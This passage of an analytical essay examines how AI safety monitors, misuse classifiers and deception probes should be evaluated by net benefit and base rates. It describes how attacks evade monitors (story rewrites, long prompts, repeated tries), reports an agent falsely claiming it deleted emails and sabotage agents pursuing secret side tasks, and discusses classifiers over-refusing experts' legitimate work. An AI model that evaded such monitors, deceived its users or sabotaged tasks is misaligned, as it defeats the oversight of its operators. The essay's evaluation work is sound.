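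Interventions can also turn successes into failures. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when AI agents would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening reduced one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%.

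They call the share of failing tasks that an intervention rescues r, and the share of successful tasks that it ruins d. If p is the failure rate without intervention, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). This has the same form as the threshold h/(h + b). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small improvement, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. A pilot is a sensible precaution, but d is uncertain in a pilot this small, since the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run.

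For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the resulting action fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, an alarm that triggers a retry gets credit when the second attempt succeeds by chance.

### Equal risk, different actions

With constant b and h, an operator needs only the probability p that a case is positive. If they vary, the rule for case i is to flag it when

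p_i × b_i > (1 − p_i) × h_i,

and two cases with the same probability can need different actions.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found many such cases. They replayed AI agents' attempts at simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, because even the expert could no longer succeed. Recalibration can't separate these two groups, since it gives cases with the same score the same new score. In one test, it reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

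Changing what the predictor learned helped much more. With the same inputs and type of model, training it to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took over when a controller handed over. The controller trained on the results of interventions handed over fewer tasks than one based on failure risk (35% versus 48%) and succeeded more often (45% versus 37%).

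The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks, so risk alone is sometimes good enough. The method also needs an environment that researchers can replay. They can replay a coding agent's test environment, but not a real user's reaction to a blocked request.

### Repeated flags on the same case

Correct flags are worth less when they overlap. If a block ends a conversation, further flags on that conversation prevent no more harm, but a benchmark that scores every step may count each flag as another success.

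*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a dataset in which 72 harmful interactions contributed about seven rows each, while 125 benign ones contributed fewer than two each. A guard model had an F1 score of 0.90 when every row counted equally and 0.72 when every interaction did. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, hardly changed (0.75 and 0.78). The guard still separated harmful from benign cases, but long harmful interactions had inflated the row-level F1 score.

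Net benefit should be counted in the unit the action affects, which is conversations if a flag ends the conversation and users if it leads to a ban. If one person is behind 400 of Monitor A's 500 catches and the first flag leads to a ban, Monitor A has stopped at most 101 people.

### When a few cases carry most of the harm

To account for severity, one can give each positive case i a weight w_i, equal to the value of catching it compared with an ordinary catch. Net benefit then becomes

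weighted NB = (sum of w_i over caught cases)/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold for an ordinary case. False alarms can have weights too, since interrupting a doctor in an emergency does more harm than delaying a joke.

Banks already use a version of this. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that missing a fraudulent transfer costs its full amount and that acting on any transfer has a fixed cost. The bank should then act when the chance of fraud is above the cost of acting divided by the amount of the transfer. If acting costs €10, that threshold is 1% for a €1,000 transfer and 50% for a €20 transfer. The paper evaluates a detector by its savings, which are the amount of detected fraud minus the cost of all flags, as a share of the total amount of fraud.

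A bank knows the amount of a transaction before it decides whether to flag it, but a misuse monitor has to estimate how serious a request is, and researchers have to choose how much weight to give each level of severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice from AI models, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. That gives some confidence in the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

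In safety monitoring, the differences could be far larger. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in a million have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 9,000, perhaps because it would help someone build a weapon. That one conversation accounts for 90% of the harm. The share of harm that each monitor prevents depends almost entirely on whether it catches that conversation:

| | Harmful conversations caught | Harm prevented if the severe one is among them | Harm prevented if it isn't |
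|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Monitor B | 95% | 99.5% | 9.5% |

Average recall is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a monitor prevents. If A catches the severe case and B misses it, A prevents ten times as much harm as B, even though it catches about half as many conversations.

Recall would be informative if severe cases were as easy to catch as the others. The average harmful conversation is now about ten times as serious, so an operator who valued an ordinary catch at 20 false alarms should value the average catch at 200. B raises only 109 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so it becomes the better monitor. But the people behind the most serious attempts may also be the most skilled at hiding them, in which case recall on ordinary cases would overstate recall on severe ones.

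A test set with only one severe case gives a very imprecise estimate of how much harm a monitor prevents. If a monitor catches that case, its true detection rate for severe cases could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% (95% confidence interval). For Monitor A, the share of harm prevented could then be anywhere from about 7% to 95%. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 1.2, so for estimating harm, these 1,000 harmful conversations are about as informative as one or two equally weighted ones.

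To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of severe cases, a test needs about 59 severe cases, and the monitor must catch them all. If one conversation in a million is severe, collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 59 million conversations. Researchers can construct severe cases instead, but they must then assume that real attempts would look similar. A benchmark should at least report the detection rate and the number of cases for each severity level, because a single weighted average doesn't show how few cases determine it.

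The number of incidents and their total severity can also follow different trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no clear trend in the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents, while the total weighted by severity seemed to rise. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.078), and 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, so a few serious ones had a large influence on the weighted total.

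### Reviewers who stop responding

A flag sent to a person is useful only if the person pays attention to it. People tend to ignore alarms when there are too many (alarm fatigue), so the value of each correct flag depends on how many other flags they receive.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The study was observational, so differences between clinicians may explain part of these associations.

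Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that the problem is overload rather than habituation. Reducing the number of alerts should therefore help more than changing their appearance. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved.

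Ancker and colleagues cite earlier findings that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides are justified, but rates this high cast doubt on the usual assumption that reviewers act on every true positive. Monitor B gives reviewers 34 times as many flags as Monitor A. If they dismissed more than 47% of B's correct flags and none of A's, B would stop fewer harmful conversations than A, despite its much higher true positive rate.

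Reviewers may also give up on a system. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day about unusual health data. They abandoned the alerts and looked for problems by intuition, guided partly by the news. A new system that ranked the data instead of raising alerts made them 54 times as fast. The researchers also redesigned the interface, so ranking may not explain the whole gain. Ranking lets reviewers start with the most unusual cases and stop when the rest no longer seem worth their time, much like the top-K rule for a fixed review budget.

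### Accurate alerts and worse outcomes

Hospitals have tested whether alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, help patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 6,030 patients. According to an NHS summary, 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% in the group without alerts. At two non-teaching hospitals, according to Physician's Weekly, 15.6% of patients died with alerts and 8.6% without. Poor detection is unlikely to be the main reason for these disappointing results, because the alerts use the same blood test that doctors use to define the condition.

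The difference at those two hospitals may be partly chance, since it comes from a subgroup of the trial. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups were 16% more likely to receive dialysis and 45% more likely to see a kidney specialist, but most of the changes in care had no clear benefit. Their kidney injury was 9% less likely to progress, and the benefit was larger when the alert came with advice on treatment.

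*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes with automated electronic alerts, whereas three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. An operator who compares incidents before and after introducing a monitor could also overestimate its benefit, because that comparison isn't randomised either.

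A model can look more accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to give radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model's AUROC rises.

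The reverse can happen with an AI agent. Suppose a monitor predicts that 100 tasks will fail, and 90 of them would fail without intervention. If a stronger model takes over and rescues 60 of the 90, only 30 tasks fail, and the monitor's precision appears to be 30% instead of 90%. An operator who then switched the monitor off would lose the 60 rescues. In a simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after people start acting on it has no useful effect, because any useful change in treatment would have changed the outcomes.

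This problem affects predictions of what will happen more than judgements of what a request contains, since blocking a harmful request doesn't make it harmless. To measure the effect of acting on predictions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. An operator could run such a trial with alarms about ordinary agent failures, but ignoring suspected weapons requests for a trial would be hard to justify.

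### Opponents who adapt

People who misuse AI models can change their behaviour once they learn what a monitor catches, unlike tumours, which don't adapt to the tests used to detect them. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark suggest a monitor will catch unintentional violations, but don't show how robust it is against a deliberate adversary.

A persistent attacker can get past a monitor with a high detection rate. If the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Catching one attempt is then worth little unless it prevents further attempts, for example through a ban. Net benefit can also understate a monitor's value, because it doesn't count attacks that people never attempt for fear of detection.

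Since past true positive rates may not last, an operator can calculate how far they could fall before the decision changes. Suppose catching one harmful conversation is worth 500 false alarms, and there are still 1,000 harmful conversations per million. If Monitor A's true positive rate stays at 50%, Monitor B is better as long as its own rate stays above about 60%. Below 10%, B would be worse than having no monitor. A would be worse than no monitor only below 0.2%, because it raises so few false alarms.

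## Misuse detectors

Google DeepMind set the thresholds for its Gemini probes by weighing false alarms against misses, which comes close to choosing by decision utility. Anthropic capped its classifiers' false alarms and caught as many attacks as it could within that limit. The papers on these systems don't report how rare misuse is in real traffic, so readers can't tell how many false alarms either developer would accept to prevent one miss.

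### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured errors on attacks, on ordinary traffic, and on hard negatives, which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They then combined the three kinds of error into one number:

error = (50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate + 2 × FPR on hard negatives) / 57.

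The published totals match this formula if one first averages the rates across the several test sets of each kind. For example, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, on average wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 16.9% of hard negatives and missed 11.5% of attacks, which gives an error of 2.0%.

The weights of 50 and 5 seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates. In a million prompts with a base rate of 0.1%, one percentage point of the false positive rate is about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of the miss rate is only 10 attacks. To find the exchange rate, one can compare the formula with the average harm per prompt, h × (1 − π) × FPR + b × π × (1 − TPR). The two agree if

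h/b = 10 × π/(1 − π).

| Base rate π | False alarms as bad as one miss | Threshold probability t |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The same weights can therefore correspond to very different judgments about harm. With these weights, the best policy is to flag a prompt if its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts, whatever the base rate. (Maximizing Youden's index gives the same rule, with a factor of one instead of ten.) If attacks became ten times as frequent, an operator whose view of the harms hadn't changed should lower the threshold, but the best threshold under these weights would stay the same.

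Kramár and colleagues seem to justify the weights partly by the rarity of attacks, so the weights combine a judgement about harm with a guess about frequency. Weighting error rates is convenient when the base rate is unknown, but another developer might copy the weights for a product in which 1% of requests are attacks, and would then treat a miss as no worse than ten false alarms. Stating the assumed base rate, or how many false alarms equal one miss at several base rates, would prevent this.

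The weight of 2 on hard negatives has a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag legitimate security questions occasionally, but if such questions make up 1% of traffic, the weights make a false alarm on one count about four times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt. At 3.8% of traffic the two count equally, and at 10% a false alarm on a security question counts about a third as much. The paper's overview of its datasets lists no hard negatives among those used to set thresholds, so this weight affects which classifier looks best but not its threshold.

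Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The change reverses the ranking of two language models used as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more attacks than Flash (19% versus 12% on average) but raises fewer false alarms. Pro therefore has a lower error than Flash with the old weights (0.94% versus 1.32%) but a higher one with the new weights (2.21% versus 2.04%). The ranking switches at a miss weight of about 3.7. Nothing in the paper ties the weight to the harm a successful cyberattack does.

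### A net-benefit statement for one probe

The paper reports results for its selected probe design under both sets of weights, which makes it possible to restate them as net benefit. The error rates below are from the paper. The rest are assumptions:

- One prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and 1% of prompts are legitimate security questions.
- All prompts are short, and the error rates measured on short test prompts carry over to real traffic without any drift in the threshold.
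- Every catch is worth the same, which also means that Gemini would have answered every attack it received.
- Every false alarm does the same harm.

| Per million prompts | Probe chosen with miss weight 1 | Probe chosen with miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 833 | 914 |
| False alarms | 2,278 | 7,594 |
| Precision | 27% | 11% |
| Net benefit if a catch is worth 20 false alarms | 719 | 535 |
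| Net benefit if a catch is worth 100 false alarms | 810 | 838 |

Under these assumptions, if a catch is worth 100 false alarms, the second probe does as much good as a probe that catches 838 of the 1,000 attacks and raises no false alarms. It is the better choice if a catch is worth more than about 65 false alarms.

The assumed base rate matters more than the choice between the two probes. If only one prompt in 100,000 is an attack and a catch is still worth 100 false alarms, both probes are worse than no monitor, with net benefits of −15 and −67 catches per million prompts. At that base rate, the first probe is worth running only if a catch is worth more than about 270 false alarms, and the second only if a catch is worth more than about 830.

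Attackers who adapt would also lower these figures. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, and the second probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, compared with 9% of the originals. If every attacker did this, the probe would catch 575 attacks per million prompts instead of 914. At 100 false alarms per catch, its net benefit would be 499.

Long prompts are another weak point. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. One design that takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt missed none, but wrongly flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe, which takes the highest average over short stretches of text, missed 3% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. A developer whose customers often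 paste in whole codebases would need to give results on long prompts more weight than a developer of a simple chatbot would.

### When the probe defers to a language model

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts whose probe scores fall between the two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, they first send every prompt to Flash, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning where this adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Error can fall at first because the probe correctly classifies some prompts with extreme scores that Flash gets wrong. Continuing the reassignment until the probe classifies every prompt gives the lowest error available at each level of compute.

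The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the compute. The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to the prompts it defers. The paper reports that the cascade defers 8% of prompts at its lowest-error point in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in compute is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

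Some points on this curve require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues point out that random decisions could help attackers, who can repeat a request until it gets through. The point with the lowest error needs no randomness.

That point is best only if calls to Flash are free. An operator who also cares about computing cost should stop deferring prompts when the next reduction in error is no longer worth the extra calls. This requires an exchange rate between errors and computing cost, as well as one between false alarms and misses.

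### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that screen both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and has a language model generate training examples from it. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

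People paid to attack an early version spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For an improved version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. The limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a rate of 5% on single-turn ones, and an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

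With the improved classifiers, the system refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations, so the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The refusal rate also depends on which topics are forbidden. This version covered only chemical weapons, and the same method with the early version's constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic.

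Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper compares four systems:

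| System | Computing overhead, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

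A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Counting these vulnerabilities is a useful way to measure robustness against determined attackers, because it counts workable methods rather than individual prompts. But attackers found only one in the last system, in about 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, we would expect them to find 1.7, so the two systems may be equally robust. The last system also refuses more queries than the third. Its clearest advantage is that it needs an eighth of the computing power.

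Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, they measured 0.073% for the older design in the first row, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

The share of queries refused includes both catches and false alarms, so interpreting it requires the base rate. If one query in 1,000 were dangerous, a system that refused 0.05% of queries would miss at least half of the dangerous ones. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer. If there were 10 per million queries and the system caught them all, about 490 of its 500 refusals would be false alarms, and it would be worth running if a catch were worth more than 49 false alarms. On the same assumptions, the early version that refused 44% of traffic would be worth running only if a catch were worth more than about 44,000 false alarms. Many people would accept that ratio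 for a weapon that could kill thousands, but few would accept it for minor misuse.

### False alarms among legitimate experts

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher one for people whose work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless questions:

| Harmless cases | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase in refusals) |
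| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat users | 3.4% (in addition to the model's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |

If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions like those in GPQA would have a 95% chance of at least one wrong refusal, compared with about 4% for someone who had ten ordinary conversations. Exam questions differ from what chemists ask at work, but it is plausible that chemists would also get more wrong refusals, since advanced chemistry has more in common with making weapons than homework does.

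Net benefit multiplies the number of false alarms by their average harm, so it doesn't show whether they are spread across all users or concentrated on a few chemists. Concentrated false alarms are probably worse, because an ordinary user can rephrase a question after a rare refusal, but a chemist whose questions are often blocked may have to give up on the product. A developer could account for this by giving more weight to repeated false alarms on the same person, or by reporting net benefit separately for each profession.

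Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams than smaller ones that caught the same share of attacks. They therefore attribute the problem to a lack of capability and think better classifiers can fix it. But efforts to use less compute may increase false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their language-model classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe still flagged more benign scientific requests.

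Some refusals of legitimate work don't count as false alarms because the policy calls for them. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign ones. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this every day but still expects to block such requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. If 99 of 100 blocked requests of this kind come from professionals, the classifier's precision is 100% measured against the policy but 1% against actual misuse, and net benefit should be calculated from the second figure.

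Fable 5 shows how much such policies can affect experts. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. In tests affected by the safeguards, the model's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM security researcher who found that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

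A false alarm does less harm when the user gets an answer from a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it. The difference of about five percentage points is a rough estimate of what a user loses, although the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

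Anthropic defends blocking almost all biology queries at launch on the grounds that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. On that comparison, a very broad classifier does more good than withholding the model. This argument weakened once Anthropic had a better classifier. The August update let through many more everyday health questions, educational questions and clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design queries still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

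Anthropic's longer-term answer is to verify who is asking, and its Life Sciences Verification Program already gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards on some models. This follows from correcting for base rates. If verified researchers are 100 times less likely to have harmful intent than other people who send the same request, a 5% chance of harm becomes about 0.05%. A developer could then reasonably answer the researcher and block the others, using the same threshold probability for both. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors, including some states, disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. These actors may be the most likely to pass a check, and catching one could be worth far more than an average catch.

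### What developers disclose

Kramár and colleagues disclose the most about how they weigh errors. If the reader supplies a base rate, their weights can be converted into the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues report compute overhead and the share of real traffic refused, but they don't quantify how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The main results of all three papers leave out the base rate, the precision of flags in real traffic and any check of calibration.

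In its posts on Fable 5, Anthropic explains its reasons qualitatively. In the biology post, it calls the possible harm from misuse catastrophic but doesn't report how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers catch. In its safety report on the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. This comparison helps users know what to expect but doesn't show whether the change did more good than harm.

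OpenAI's figures don't measure the decision utility of its misuse detectors. Its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra measure the model's own behaviour, with the safeguards around it switched off. They use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* does test classifiers, and reports an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation dataset for the larger of two open models. A classifier would get that score if it caught 71% of harmful messages with no false alarms, or if it caught all of them but 29% of its flags were wrong. An operator who bans flagged users would want the first classifier, while one who sends flagged messages to a second check would probably want the other.

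Developers may have good reasons to keep exact thresholds secret, since attackers could use them. Precision is less sensitive, and it would be enough to calculate the net benefit of a system at its current threshold. If F is the share of traffic flagged and P is precision,

NB = F × (P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t)).

Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. If its precision were 10%, those refusals would include 50 catches and 450 false alarms, and refusing would be worthwhile if the benefit of one catch exceeded the harm of 9 false alarms. At 1% precision, the benefit of one catch would have to exceed the harm of 99. Reading a random sample of 200 refused queries would easily distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't reveal how many dangerous requests the system misses.

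## Deception detectors

Two recent studies of deception detectors report AUROCs of about 0.98. At a 1% false positive rate, one detector catches 19% of its positive cases and the other catches 73%. The results differ partly because the studies count different things as a case. Neither study can show that acting on the detector's flags would do more good than harm, mainly because nobody knows how often AI models deceive people in ordinary use.

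### How probes and text monitors score deception

Text monitors are language models that rate how suspicious an agent's words and actions look, while probes use a model's activations.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for training a probe, developed by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Researchers present a true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens (pieces of words) so that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true. The probe learns to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions. It scores a new answer by averaging its scores for the answer's tokens.

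Other probes rely on a follow-up question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) add a question after each step an agent takes, such as whether it did anything the user did not ask for. They fill in the answer "No" and, separately, "Yes", and the score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. They trained their probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false.

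### Similar AUROCs, different recall

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents report honestly on everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each task puts the agent under some pressure, such as a broken tool or a conflicting order, but always allows an honest report. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

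The researchers replayed runs by Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. (A run is everything an agent does on one task.) The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Recall (95% confidence interval) |
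|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 19% (8% to 35%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 57% (40% to 73%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% (91% to 100%) |

Recall triples between the first row and the second. Karne's thresholds shifted by at least that much between two collections of ordinary prompts, so an operator who aimed for the first row's results might get the second row's, or vice versa.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on two sabotage benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In both, some agents have secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task alongside the user's task. For example, an agent asked to repay a user's friends for a holiday also schedules a payment of 5,000 to another account. Every step from the start of the side task onwards is a positive case, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs are negative cases.

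On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena, a probe called EFC had an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 97.6% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, when both monitored Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba. Although these AUROCs differ by only 0.4 percentage points, EFC flagged 73% of the harmful steps at a false positive rate of 1%, while Haiku flagged 35% at the same rate on the same steps. EFC also flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen's harmful steps than another text monitor, the open model Kimi K3.

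These results probably overstate the probes' performance somewhat. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall, so the false positive rate is 1% by construction and could be higher on new tasks. For BashArena, they also chose a follow-up question about "a hidden side task" because more general questions gave too many false alarms. An operator wouldn't know in advance which question to ask. The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes outperform monitors that can.

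The best detector can also change with the threshold. On SHADE-Arena, these are the results for two detectors monitoring Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia:

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Recall of a linear probe | Recall of Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 0% |
| 2% | 64% | 17% |
| 5% | 79% | 89% |

Haiku refuses to rate some steps, and the researchers count each refusal as the highest suspicion score. More than 1% of the harmless steps share that score, so Haiku can't flag anything without exceeding the 1% limit on false positives. At a 5% limit, it catches more than the probe.

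The weakest results come from Bajwa and Poesio, who tested five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROCs were between 0.95 and 1 on examples like those in the training data, but between 0.57 and 0.72 on 398 honest and 398 deceptive answers from two other datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of those deceptive answers, compared with 1% for flagging answers at random.

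Most of the drop came from the harder of the two datasets, where honest and deceptive answers differ in wording and the best AUROC was 0.71. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the answers have the same wording and only the instructions before them differ. The best AUROC there was 0.99, but the dataset has only 27 honest answers, so a single false alarm would make the false alarm rate nearly 4%. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly don't report recall at a 1% false alarm rate for any test set with fewer than 100 negative cases.

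### A threshold computed over tokens

Apollo Research's own probes, from its 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, did much better on the harder dataset, with an AUROC of 0.96 on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Apollo reported that the probes caught 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated this work at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the 96% recall only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

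This can happen when long answers dominate the pool of tokens. Suppose that 98 honest answers have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and two have five high-scoring tokens each. The high scores make up only 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold computed over tokens. But both short answers may exceed that threshold, which would make the false positive rate 2% of answers instead of 1%.

AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, so this mistake couldn't affect it.

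### False alarms per turn and per run

The *AgentDecept* results mix two units, because recall is the share of deceptive runs that the probe catches but the false positive rate is the share of neutral turns that it flags. If a probe wrongly flags a share f of turns, and its mistakes are independent, the share of honest runs of n turns with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per turn | Honest runs of 16 turns flagged | Honest runs of 50 turns flagged |
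|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 39% |
| 2% | 28% | 64% |
| 5% | 56% | 92% |

Runs in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns, so an operator who stops each run at the first flag and expects to interrupt 1% of honest runs could interrupt 15% of them. If the runs have 50 turns, that could rise to nearly 40%.

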